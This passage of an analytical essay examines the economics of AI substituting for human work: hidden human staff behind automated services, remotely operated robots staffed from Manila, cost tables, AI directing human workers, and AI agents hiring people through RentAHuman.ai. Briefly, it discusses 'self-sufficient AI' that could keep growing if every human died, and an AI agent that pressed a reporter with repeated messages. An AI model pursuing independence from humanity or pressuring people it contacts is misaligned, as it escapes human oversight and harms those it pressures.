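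Lessin blames Fin's difficulties on liability, which cheaper labour wouldn't fix. An assistant that books a hotel gets blamed for the hotel's mistakes and may have to pay for them out of a small fee. Suppose Fin charges $15 for the 15 minutes it spends booking a $600 room. If one booking in 100 goes wrong and Fin refunds the room, refunds average $6 per booking, so Fin would have to charge $21 to cover them. Free AI labour would bring that down to $6, but no lower unless the AI also made fewer mistakes or took on less responsibility. Liability therefore reduces the benefit of cheap AI without cancelling it, at least at this error rate.

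Customers also tended to believe they could have done the job faster themselves. Lessin considers this mostly an illusion, but a former user of Magic, a rival service, gave the same reason for leaving. An AI could avoid some of that frustration because its customers wouldn't have to wait for a worker to become available. But a restaurant that doesn't answer the phone would delay an AI as much as a person.

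Lessin doubts that language models will make assistants a good business, partly because customers could take their stored preferences to a competitor. But if competition keeps prices low, people may use AI assistants heavily even though their suppliers earn little.

### When software took over

If high cost was the obstacle, use should have grown once software replaced the people, but none of these services provides a good test of that. Facebook kept an automated feature called M suggestions, but it only proposed short replies and actions inside conversations, and could not run errands. Prosecutors say Nate added simple bots in autumn 2021 to handle some purchases alongside its contractors, but they don't report whether shoppers bought more as a result.

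In 2024 Presto introduced a version called "Pure AI", which passed difficult orders to the restaurant's own staff. The company promised faster service and fewer interventions, but gave no evidence that restaurants bought more of it. Part of the work moved from lower-paid workers abroad to higher-paid workers on site, so the restaurant didn't save the full cost of the remote staff.

Just Walk Out did spread among other companies, from about 140 locations in April 2024 to more than 170 when Amazon improved its AI later that year, according to IoT World Today's *Amazon Upgrades AI in 'Just Walk Out' Tech for Seamless Shopping*. By 2026 Amazon counted more than 360. It announced at the same time that it would close its own Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh stores, because it had not found "the right economic model" for expanding them. Amazon did not disclose both how much human checking each sale needed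 and what it charged, so the growth elsewhere is not good evidence that price had been the obstacle. The system may have spread because it became cheaper, because it became more accurate, or because Amazon concentrated on stadiums and airports, where people are in a hurry.

### Successes that stay out of sight

These cases are a biased sample, since a company whose hidden staff do good work at a profit has little reason to publicise them. Much of the detail about Presto and Nate comes from regulators and prosecutors, who became involved because of what the companies had told investors. Presto fully described its use of people only after it learned of the SEC's investigation.

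Press attention is biased in the same direction. The Information says most people ignored its report on Amazon's reviewers in 2023, and the report spread widely only when Amazon pulled the system from its grocery stores a year later. Mexico Business News' *Amazon Reportedly Hires Humans to Monitor Just Walk Out Purchases* mentions two other companies that had people working behind their AI, the scheduling service x.ai and the expenses company Expensify, but gives no figures for their staff or sales.

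The SEC's order against Presto may describe a less publicized success. Presto's largest voice customer used technology from another company, Hi Auto, and Presto's executives understood that human agents supported it "to some extent". The units running Hi Auto's technology stayed in service, and Presto kept installing them in more of the customer's restaurants. Nobody has published how much of the work people did or whether Hi Auto made money from it. If many such services exist, the known failures make human help at human prices look less viable than it is, and a forecaster who relies on those failures will underestimate the demand that AI could meet.

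## Robots operated by people at a distance

In 2023 Sanders argued that robot bodies must be holding robots back, because plenty of people would operate a robot for $1 an hour and nobody was hiring them. But about 60 people in Manila's financial district now earn not much more than $1 an hour watching over robots that restock drinks in Japanese convenience stores.

In nearly all the larger deployments, the robots do most of the work themselves, and a person takes over when one gets stuck. Robots that a person steers from start to finish, as Beane imagined for the landscaper, are still rare outside a few fields such as surgery, bomb disposal and undersea work. Sanders's observation still holds for those robots, because each needs a full-time operator, but it doesn't hold when several robots share one.

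### Shelf-stocking from Manila

Robots from the Tokyo start-up Telexistence are in the back rooms of more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson stores, according to the news organisation Rest of World, quoted in Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*. When a robot drops a can, an operator at the Philippine company Astro Robotics may put on a virtual-reality headset and use joysticks to pick it up. Telexistence has also started a pilot in some of Tokyo's 7-Eleven stores.

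The company originally hired its operators in Tokyo. SoraNews24's *Convenience store robot pilots wanted wages start at 1450 yen per hour* (2022) gives their starting pay as $11.41 an hour at the exchange rate of the time. Operators in Manila earn $250 to $315 a month, about as much as call-centre agents, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore*. For a 40-hour week, that is $1.40 to $1.80 an hour, roughly 85% less than in Tokyo.

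The number of robots each person looks after is less clear. Outsource Accelerator reports that one operator handles up to 50 robots, and that the robots falter about 4% of the time. If that meant 4% of their working hours, an operator with 50 robots would have two in trouble at any moment, on average, and could never catch up. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* describes a more manageable workload of about 50 interventions in an eight-hour shift, each lasting up to five minutes, which would fill at most a little over half the shift. The 4% may therefore be a share of tasks rather than of time.

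Judging by the number of staff, operators probably have fewer than 50 robots each. The 60 operators monitor the stores day and night. If they all work five eight-hour shifts a week, about 14 are on duty at once, each with about 20 of the 300 robots.

### Pavements, homes and roads

Delivery robots have reached a similar ratio. Woowa Brothers, which runs the Korean delivery app Baemin, has operated robots commercially in Seoul for two years. Rojas (2026) reports in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that they now cover 99.2% of their distance without help. Remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of the original number, so one operator can supervise more than 20 robots instead of two or three.

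If robots needed an operator only 0.8% of the time, one person could in theory look after 125 of them. But a robot stuck at a kerb takes up an operator's time without covering any distance, and several may get stuck at once. In the United States, Serve Robotics runs more than 2,000 delivery robots. Rojas reports that the company's new navigation software cut interventions by a third and raised speeds by more than 50% in crowded places.

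Homes are harder because there are more kinds of task and every house is different. The best-known home robot is Neo, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American start-up 1X, which began taking orders in October 2025. It Can Think's *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* gives Neo's price as $20,000, or about $500 a month. When Neo can't do a task, customers can let a remote operator take over, and 1X can use the recording to teach the robot. People teleoperated Neo in large parts of the launch videos. In a journalist's early trial, Neo spent five minutes trying to load three items into a dishwasher.

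For $500 a month, a customer could instead hire a cleaner for 20 hours at $25 an hour. If a person needs 20 seconds for those three dishes, Neo was working at a fifteenth of human speed, and at that rate it would have to work ten hours a day to do as much as the cleaner. One early trial is weak evidence of how fast Neo will become, but it shows that a teleoperated robot could be far from paying for itself even at a price that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would have considered very low.

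Vehicles are a different sort of test, because a car or a forklift is clearly good enough physically for its job. Even so, two well-known ventures failed. Starsky Robotics used remote drivers for the first and last miles of lorry trips, with software driving on the motorway, and closed in 2020. Phantom Auto, whose technology let people drive warehouse forklifts from an office, closed in 2024. Both had failed to raise more money, which is only indirect evidence of what customers would have paid. But remote forklifts are hard to sell because, if each one still needs a driver, the warehouse saves only the difference in wages and the time drivers spend waiting, and it has to pay for cameras and a reliable connection.

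Other companies rely less on remote driving. In 2024 the German company Vay launched a service in Las Vegas in which a remote driver brings a rental car to the customer, who then drives it. Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves, and its remote assistants mostly help the software interpret confusing situations rather than steer.

### Which cost is too high

These figures can go into the cost formula, which divides the combined hourly cost of the robot body and its operator by the robot's output relative to that of a worker on site.

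Each shelf robot replaces only one to three hours of human work a day, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Telexistence to install AI re-stocking robots in 300 convenience stores across Japan*. If two hours is typical, a robot that is available and monitored for 24 hours does a twelfth of what a person would do in that time. Replacing one hour of human work therefore costs twelve times the robot's hourly cost.

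The table assumes a shelf robot lasts five years and costs either $20,000 or $50,000, which are guesses. It assumes Neo lasts 20,000 working hours, the figure Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used, and has one operator. Operators earn $1.60 an hour, and each looks after 20 shelf robots. The table counts upkeep as zero.

| Robot and driver | Body, per hour | Operator, per hour | Relative output | Cost of matching one hour of on-site work |
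|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf robot at $20,000 | $0.46 | $0.08 | 1/12 | $6.40 |
| Shelf robot at $50,000 | $1.14 | $0.08 | 1/12 | $14.70 |
| Neo with a remote operator | $1.00 | $1.60 | 1/15 | $39.00 |
| Neo with a free AI, same speed | $1.00 | $0 | 1/15 | $15.00 |
| Neo with a free AI, half human speed | $1.00 | $0 | 1/2 | $2.00 |

If a shop worker in Tokyo costs about $11 an hour, the $20,000 shelf robot pays for itself but the $50,000 one doesn't. Replacing the operators with a free AI would save only about $1 per hour of work replaced, which is not enough to make the $50,000 robot pay for itself.

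However, Astro Robotics presumably charges more than it pays its staff. Philippine outsourcing firms take in about $11 per worker-hour on average. At that rate, the operators would add $6.60 instead of $1, which is more than the $20,000 body adds, and a free AI would halve the total. So replacing the operator can save a lot even if the robot rarely needs help, provided the robot is cheap and idle for most of the day.

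The shelf robot's main problem is that it does only one job, and a shop has a limited number of drinks to put out. Moving its arm faster wouldn't help much, but if it could also do six hours of other work each day, the cost of matching an hour of on-site work would fall by three quarters. Humanoids are attractive because they could in principle do many jobs in the same shop. Neo has plenty of possible work, but it was extremely slow, at least in the dishwasher trial.

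An operator of pavement robots who earns $10 an hour would cost $4 per robot-hour when supervising two or three robots, but 50 cents when supervising 20. Most of the possible saving on labour has therefore already happened. A speed increase like the one Serve reports would matter more if it applied to whole trips, because it would cut the total cost of each delivery, including the robot, by a third.

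For now, the most capable general AI models can cost far more to run as robot drivers than the people they would replace. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the driver of a two-armed robot, at about $5 per attempt at a task, enough to pay a Manila operator for three hours. Smaller models built only for controlling robots should cost much less to run.

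### Bodies or brains

In a conversation in Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy Lee disagree about why humanoid robots aren't more useful. Cotra asks whether the robots' bodies or their brains are the problem. She leans towards brains, as with self-driving cars. With cars, it was fairly clear that the brains were the problem, because people had been driving the same cars for decades.

A skilled remote operator can provide the same kind of evidence about a humanoid robot, because the robot's body can do any task the operator completes with it. For example, *It Can Think* describes a robot from the Chinese start-up Sharpa that dealt blackjack at a robotics conference under a person's control, so its hands can evidently handle playing cards.

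Lee doubts that existing robot hands can match human hands, but he worries as much about energy use, reliability and repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. A short demonstration doesn't test any of this, whether a person or an AI controls the robot. Repairs can easily cost more than the robot. If a $20,000 robot lasted 20,000 hours but needed a $500 repair every 100 hours, the repairs would cost $5 an hour, compared with $1 an hour for the robot.

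Lee's example is Starship, whose delivery robots he saw at a university six years before the conversation. They are boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. They seemed to work well, and Lee expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that maintenance and thin profits are part of the reason. He also argues that a simpler machine can often do 90% of a job more cheaply than a humanoid if a person carries the parts to it. The shelf robots, for example, handle the drinks and leave the rest of the shop to the staff.

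Lee thinks humanoids with poor hands could still be useful. If the robots were cheap and reliable, people could adapt their surroundings to suit them, for instance by fitting machines with bigger knobs.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that nobody has built jointed fingers with the strength, toughness and working life that industry needs, and that most robots still grip with two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Brooks thinks companies that train robots on video alone are leaving out touch, the information that matters most. He has a commercial stake in the question, though his argument about touch doesn't depend on it. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who think humanoids will make them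 obsolete.

### What a remote operator cannot feel

Touch is also the main reason to be careful about using human operators to test a robot's body. Brooks describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches, fumbled and took about four times as long. Her strength, agility and mental ability were unchanged. By the measure used in the cost formula, losing feeling in her fingertips cut her output to about a quarter.

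Remote operators have lost much more than that. Brooks quotes a colleague, the roboticist Benjie Holson, who says that operators using the usual equipment can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists, have no sense of touch, and find it hard to do more with the fingers than open and close them. Holson guesses that they can place things to within one to three centimetres, which is precise enough for folding towels but not for threading a needle.

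Delay adds to the difficulty. Manila is about 1,860 miles from Tokyo, slightly beyond the theoretical limit that Beane gave for comfortable control. A signal takes about 30 milliseconds to get there and back through optical fibre, and processing the video takes longer. An operator retrieving a dropped can has time to work slowly and wait for the picture to catch up, but that wouldn't work for catching a can as it falls.

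An operator's success is therefore much better evidence about the robot's body than an operator's failure. If a person can do a task with a reduced sense of touch and a slight delay, the body is adequate for that task. If the person can't, a good AI might still manage, because it can run close to the robot to reduce the delay and use sensor readings that nobody knows how to pass on to a human hand. It Can Think notes that Figure's latest humanoid has touch sensors in its hands and that Neo can estimate forces from the tendons that move its joints. An AI that learns by trial and error could use these signals directly, whereas one that only copies a remote operator would also copy the operator's clumsiness.

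This weakens Sanders's argument from the absence of teleoperated robots, because some of the low output that made them unprofitable came from the remote link and would disappear without a human operator. The argument remains strong where the robot lacks useful sensors, which Brooks thinks is still true of most delicate work.

### What AI drivers achieved in 2026

If the robots stay the same, any gain in performance must come from better software. Recent gains have been large. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which tracks robot-control software on a set of standard tests, found that its measure of relative ability rose more than ninefold between August and November 2026, compared with 2.4-fold in the year before. On the five tests it has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best software completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%. General language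 models now hold the top two places. But robots are still slow, and most of the tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

Robots had made no measurable progress for a year on precision tasks, where one might expect their bodies to be the limit. Then, in the same three months, the best system's odds of success on these tasks rose 21-fold. On these tests at least, Cotra seems to have been right about what was limiting the robots.

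Holson's own forecast was also too cautious. In September 2025 he published a set of challenges for humanoids, such as hanging up a men's dress shirt and opening a door with a key, and thought home robots were 15 years away. Brooks used the same challenges to illustrate how much robots still had to improve. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, robots beat the test within months.

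The most relevant trial for factories used Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 humanoids from the American company Apptronik worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. They picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and the robots succeeded 96% of the time.

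Google didn't disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran, so outsiders can't work out the cost of sorting a bracket. The number of mistakes also depends on what counts as one attempt. If the 96% applies to single brackets and a robot handles one every 20 seconds, it makes about seven mistakes an hour, and someone has to correct them. Staff in Manila do this for the shelf robots in Japan, which also falter about 4% of the time.

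Robot hands are still unreliable at some tasks. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives results for the previous version of the model. Using five-fingered hands, an Apollo robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time. It succeeded in 32% of attempts with a dustpan and 40% with a ziplock bag. The same hand did both bulb tasks, so strength and reach can't explain the difference. Screwing a bulb in requires finding the thread, which people do largely by feel. This fits Brooks's argument, although better software might also learn to do it by sight.

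A simulation removes some of these complications, such as motors wearing out. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put language models in control of a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting.

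That is impressive for a model not built to control robots, but it covers none of Lee's concerns. The score also doesn't show whether the other 39 attempts failed because of the model or the G1's hands. Comparing it with the score of a skilled person operating the same simulated robot would help answer that.

Another simulated contest shows more clearly how a robot can fail because of the model controlling it rather than its body. In October 2026, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reported on four leading language models that controlled robots through the same software. They beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but a specialised model did better at opening doors, pouring and restocking. One language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that it couldn't lift it. When the researchers told it to hold the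 handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both arms, which showed that the robot's body could already do the task.

A model's success also depends on how it connects to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control each joint directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot. In Toropov's test of picking out the right object, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it guided the arms from camera images. When the model could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test.

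A language model that supervises a specialised controller does much the same job as an operator in Manila. Both monitor a machine that mostly runs on its own and work out what to do when something unexpected happens. This may be the easiest part of robot work for AI to take over, since it needs more understanding than dexterity. But at $5 an attempt, the model would cost far more than the operators, who earn $1.60 an hour and handle about six interventions in that time.

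### Operators who train their replacements

Each time an operator helps a robot recover from an error, Telexistence gets a recording of the problem and its solution. It gives these recordings to Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI for robots, so that the robots can learn to recover by themselves. One problem they are meant to learn to handle is a bottle that has fallen over inside a shelf, which ordinary software had struggled with because bottles can fall in so many ways. The stated aim is to fully automate the work that operators do now.

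Recordings of robot movements have also become a product. Telexistence's "Motion Data Factory", announced in *Launching a Robotic Motion Dataset Generation Service in January 2026*, sells them to other companies and to universities, priced by length and difficulty. In Shenzhen, workers at the start-up IO-AI Tech wear headsets and motion-tracking gear to operate humanoid robots meant for factories and shops, according to the University of Georgia's *Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job*.

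At Manila wages, the labor to collect this kind of data would be cheap. It Can Think says that Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours of recordings in a year for its first model. Paying operators $1.60 an hour for that would cost $16,000, less than the price of one Neo. The robots, engineers and workspace cost far more. It Can Think estimates that collecting as much robot data as language models have text might cost $1 billion.

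This makes the number of teleoperated robots harder to interpret. A company may run them at a loss because it wants the recordings, just as investors paid for the hidden staff at Nate and Presto. Growth in teleoperation would then suggest that companies expect to automate the work soon, not that remote operators have become worth their cost. Sanders treated the lack of operators as a sign that robots were far off. If companies now hire many operators, those jobs may not last long.

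Teleoperated robots may not appear in large numbers. Tesla has moved away from teleoperation for its Optimus humanoid, and Brooks cites a report that its workers instead wear cameras while they fold shirts and pick things up. If video of people using their own hands is enough to train robots, companies could go straight from human workers to autonomous robots. Forecasters who were waiting for a boom in teleoperation as an early warning would then miss the change.

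Where robots do have operators, each operator has so far come to supervise more and more robots, rather than all operators suddenly losing their jobs. A company that packs online orders using software from Physical Intelligence reports that its robots have needed less help with each new version. In Seoul, the number of robots per operator rose from two or three to 20 in two years. The last few interventions may be the slowest to remove. Lee recalls that Waymo's software already handled 99% of situations ten years ago, when nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Telexistence (2025) and Seven-Eleven Japan plan to have AI-controlled humanoids start work in the chain's shops in 2029.

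## People who carry out instructions from AI

Shelf robots in Japan do the physical work and need a person when something unexpected happens. An AI without a good robot could try the reverse, deciding what to do and having a person with a phone, smart glasses or an earpiece do it. This is the other meaning of "teleoperated human". If it works, AI could change physical work before capable robots exist. The stand-in argument would then underestimate AI, because it assumes an AI without a body can do only what a remote worker can.

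In the cautious case of Barnett's model, on-site work limits output to 1.52 times its starting level if nobody changes jobs. That limit would rise to about 3 if AI instructions doubled what every on-site worker produced, but only to 1.62 if they added 7%.

### The estimate of a tenfold gain

In *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe AI-directed labour as the first stage of a rapid industrial expansion. They assume plentiful AI that thinks as well as the best people, but no better. Workers would carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and the AI would watch and advise each of them in real time. It could use the recordings to improve how whole factories run and adjust the plans for a large project as the work went on. They expect this stage to come before robot factories because it needs only better thinking. They believe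 it could spread quite quickly, depending on regulation and how well people adapt.

Forethought's essay estimates the gain by multiplying three factors. It uses 2 for individual workers, because US labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour and studies of output within firms suggest that the very best produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Its notes define "the very best" as three standard deviations above the mean, which is roughly one worker in 700 if performance follows a bell curve.

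They use a factor of 3 for better-run firms, because studies suggest that a firm two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. They then double the total again, because many people who lost office jobs to AI would move into manual work. The product is 12, which they round to about 10 and describe as uncertain.

A more cautious version uses the low end of both productivity ranges. For the extra workers, it uses Barnett's assumption that half of the displaced remote workers move to on-site jobs.

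| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.7 |
| More people in manual work | 2 | 1.26 |
| All three multiplied | 12 | 3.2 |

Even the cautious estimate implies a huge change, and it may still be too high. The wage range doesn't isolate skill, since labourers also earn more in expensive cities and in dangerous jobs. The studies of output are better evidence that workers differ, but some of the difference comes from strength, stamina and practice, which instructions can't supply. The first two factors also overlap. Some firms are more productive partly because they employ better workers, so multiplying the factors counts that advantage twice.

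Two reader comments on the essay suggest a larger gain. One said that a bell curve may be the wrong assumption, because the best workers could be many times better than the average. The other pointed out that productivity differs far more between countries than within the United States, so a company could hire low-paid workers in India and have AI direct them. One of the essay's two authors replied that the estimate might be too low for poorer countries, but said that worker ability may not be what limits their output.

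Equipment could limit output more than skill does. A third reader noted that metal and chemical plants already run day and night, so better instructions would not add much output. Most mining also runs around the clock, but the reader thought better workers might increase its output more. The reader used an AI model's estimate that light manufacturing runs about 100 hours a week. Running the same machines for all 168 hours would raise output by 68%. The reader saw more room for improvement in repair and maintenance.

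Human advisers can stand in for AI in a rough check on how much instructions could raise an individual worker's output. A firm could already pay someone abroad $3 an hour to watch a $13-an-hour labourer through a phone camera and give advice. The adviser would only have to raise the labourer's output by 23% to be worth the money. Hardly any firms seem to do this, which is hard to explain if good instructions could double output.

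But an adviser who knows the trade and speaks the labourer's language may cost much more than $3. At $13 an hour, the adviser would have to double the labourer's output to break even, while an AI at 50 cents an hour would have to add only 4%. The lack of human advisers is therefore some evidence against a large and easy gain, but almost none against smaller gains that would be profitable only with cheap software.

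### Thousands of people or tens of millions

In Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy Lee discuss workers with earpieces as a step towards "self-sufficient AI", which Cotra defines as AI systems with enough mines, factories and robots to keep growing if every human died. Cotra asked Lee whether AI would reach an easier milestone much earlier, with a thousand people doing unskilled physical work. These people would wear cameras on their heads and the AI would direct them through earpieces, so it would not need specialists such as the staff of chip factories.

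Lee agreed that it would come earlier, though he doubted the number. He thinks a society in which AI made all the high-level decisions and told people exactly what to do would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

Lee thought such a society would need tens of millions of people. Cotra explained that the thousands would work alongside millions of robots in highly automated factories, doing the awkward steps that the machines couldn't. Lee still disagreed, because people also work in mines and forests, up telephone poles and in crawl spaces, and these places are far apart. Even if a robot did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone in Chile would have to do the rest. He was less sure of the exact number, and later said it might be millions or hundreds of millions.

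Lee's point about geography is persuasive. An operator in Manila can look after robots in 20 shops because the operator doesn't have to travel, but someone whose hands are needed must be on site. Suppose the AI's economy had 100,000 remote sites, and each needed one person on call at all hours. Covering a full week takes just over four people working 40 hours each, so the sites would need more than 400,000 people, even if each person was busy for only a few minutes a day.

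The number of people carrying out AI's instructions matters a great deal for whether AI could survive without most of humanity. It matters much less for the economy, because about 3.5 billion people already work, and 50 million would be about 1.4% of them. As long as people are willing to do the work, the economic effect of AI direction depends on how much more they produce with it. Cotra and Lee don't estimate that increase, but they assume that unskilled people with good instructions could do much of what specialists do now.

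### Skill that instructions can't supply

A reader of Forethought's essay raised a serious objection to that assumption, arguing that nobody can micromanage another person into being good at a physical task, because people learn physical skills by repetition. This would be even harder if the AI kept changing the production process, since workers would have to start practising again each time. In a reply to someone else, one of the essay's authors conceded that it was "a bit unclear" whether instruction alone could make workers as good as the best.

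In the Swedish experiment with numbed fingertips, the woman knew exactly how to light a match, so no instructions would have made her faster.

Instructions from an AI help more when a larger share of a job's time goes to working out what to do. Suppose an experienced plumber takes 20 minutes to find a fault and 40 minutes to repair it, while a beginner takes 60 minutes to find it and 80 to repair it. If an AI helps the beginner find the fault in 20 minutes, the whole job takes the beginner 100 minutes instead of 140. The beginner's output rises by 40%, but is still lower than that of the plumber, who needs only 60 minutes. Plastering a wall is nearly all handwork, so an AI could save a beginner much less time.

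However, AI could raise output without giving beginners an expert's manual skill. A beginner could point a camera at the pipes while the AI finds the fault, so that the plumber comes only for the repair. The plumber would then spend 40 minutes on each job instead of 60 and could do 50% more of them, ignoring travel time. Other jobs, such as carrying parts between machines, need no manual training. AI could also watch people practise and correct their mistakes straight away, which might shorten training without removing the need for it.

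Some of what looks like manual skill is knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee gives the example of the semiconductor industry, where thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine. He thinks that if they all disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra replies that either companies would have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, or the AI would be intelligent enough to work it out by reading and experimenting. Once an AI knew the right setting, it could tell anyone able to turn a dial, but it couldn't pass on a plasterer's feel for the wall this way.

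### Instructions, lights and glasses

Researchers have begun testing whether language models can write good instructions for physical work. *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (2026) describes several such projects. Jonek, Gerlach and Manns used a ChatGPT-based system to write assembly instructions, then checked 50 simulated variants for the right parts, operations and positions in the right order. Kelm and colleagues scored their system's instructions with BLEU and METEOR, which measure how closely a text matches a reference version. These scores measure the quality of the instructions, but not how quickly or how well a worker might follow them.

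In October 2024, Amazon presented a system for delivery vans that projects a green circle onto each package for the current stop and a red X onto the others. *Amazon unveils AI tool to help drivers find packages faster* (Soper, 2024) reported that Amazon planned to install it in 1,000 vans in 2025 and expected it to shorten a typical route by about 30 minutes.

Amazon has also tested smart glasses that show drivers directions and delivery instructions. Supply Chain Digital's *Could Amazon’s AI Glasses Power Safer Last-Mile Delivery?* says hundreds of drivers from more than a dozen delivery companies took part. The glasses saved up to 30 minutes a shift in early tests, according to GeekWire's *What it’s like to wear Amazon’s new smart glasses for delivery drivers*. Amazon executives cautioned that wider testing could change the result.

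Saving 30 minutes raises a driver's output per hour by about 7% on an eight-hour shift and about 5% on a ten-hour shift. The average gain must be smaller, because 30 minutes was the most the glasses saved. Even so, 7% of a $13 wage is about 90 cents an hour, which is too little to pay a human adviser but could be enough to pay for software. AI direction could therefore become common in jobs where nobody would have hired a person to give directions.

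These gains are far below the doubling that Davidson and Hadshar assume for individual workers, and they come from a company's tests of its own product. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Davidson and Hadshar assume an AI much more capable than the software in the glasses, and delivery firms had already given drivers planned routes and phones. A driver with neither would presumably gain more. But the tests involved people who could already drive, carry packages and find a front door, so they don't show whether an AI could guide a beginner through skilled work, which is the hardest part of the claim.

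A good trial of that would have to measure several results separately. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), which discusses smart glasses for training, recommends measuring whether learners finish the task, and also whether they remember what they did, can apply it to a new case later, and can work without the glasses. Finishing the task is enough for an employer whose staff always wear the glasses. The other measures matter if guided work is meant to replace years of practice, because they show whether people are building skill.

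In *The Shadow Boss*, Lik-Hang Lee (2026) imagines AI agents that hire people and direct them through glasses, one small movement at a time. He warns that these workers could get worse at planning and solving problems, as heavy users of satellite navigation may get worse at finding their way. He also worries that they would take the blame if an instruction turned out to be dangerous. The scenarios are imagined, so they don't show how often either would happen, but both are reasons for workers to refuse such work. Amazon says its delivery companies and their drivers will be free to decide whether to use its glasses.

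### AI agents that hire people

RentAHuman.ai, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks they can't do themselves. Its founder, Alexander Liteplo, claims in a profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator that within two weeks the site had 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue, which works out to four cents per user.

Early on, there was little work for them. Mehta and Deshkumar (*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, 2026) collected all 303 of the site's public listings on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them through the site's direct connections, though a person may have been behind some of those. The median pay was $25. The site marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of these had no record of anyone filling the job. Although the site was meant to let AI agents get physical tasks done, people could do 91.7%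 of the listed tasks remotely.

The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, offered to work for AI agents and made no money in two days. No agent contacted him, even though he asked for only $5 an hour. He then applied for jobs himself, and never heard back about one that paid $10 for listening to a podcast and posting about it. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up, and sent him ten messages within 24 hours when he hesitated.

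By the end of May, more of the tasks were physical. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and found that 48.5% required someone to act in the physical world. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779. The sites labelled the requester as human for 676 listings and as an AI agent or bot for 72. The 72 appeared under 20 names. Three quarters of the agents' listings involved physical action, compared with 45% of the humans' listings.

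The difference fits the idea that AI agents mainly need people for physical work, but YeckehZaare treats it as a hypothesis. The labels are unverified, the sample isn't random, and 30 of the 72 listings were for research fieldwork. Three quarters of 72 is also only 54 listings, on a site with hundreds of thousands of registered people. Rival sites had even fewer listings. Human Pages had one in May and none in August, while GoHireHumans had none in May and four in August.

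The listings also show that an agent that hires a person has to spend effort checking the work. More than half of the agents' listings asked for a photograph as proof, because an agent can't otherwise see whether anyone has done the job. For a $25 errand, arranging and checking that proof may take a large share of the effort, as explaining and checking did for the manager with a free helper.

RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* reported more than 787,000 profiles in December 2026, but not how many tasks had been completed. It offered people who would hold signs on busy corners, inspect shopfronts, collect packages and test apps.

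These jobs are a poor test of Davidson and Hadshar's claim, because the AI assigns an errand and the person does it without further help. Holding a sign takes no expertise, so AI direction can't make the person much more productive. A remote human assistant could have hired someone for the same errand at the same price. The low use of RentAHuman suggests that AI agents had little need for errands in the site's first few months, but it doesn't show how much an electrician or a factory worker would gain from expert advice during the job.

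## How well AI now does remote jobs, and what employers do with it

The stand-in argument uses remote workers to guess what employers would do with an AI that didn't exist when people first made the argument. AI can now do some of those workers' jobs, so researchers can give the same job to a person and to an AI and compare the results. They can also examine the financial records of firms that used to hire people for these jobs.

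### Two hundred and forty freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, the kind of work that most closely matches the argument. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, or Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI.

The researchers began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork. They dropped categories that involved physical labour, took a long time to show results, or produced something that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. They then recruited 358 freelancers, who had earned an average of $23,364 on the site, and bought 550 of their past projects. A few dozen projects came from elsewhere. The final 240 projects cover 23 categories, including 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis.

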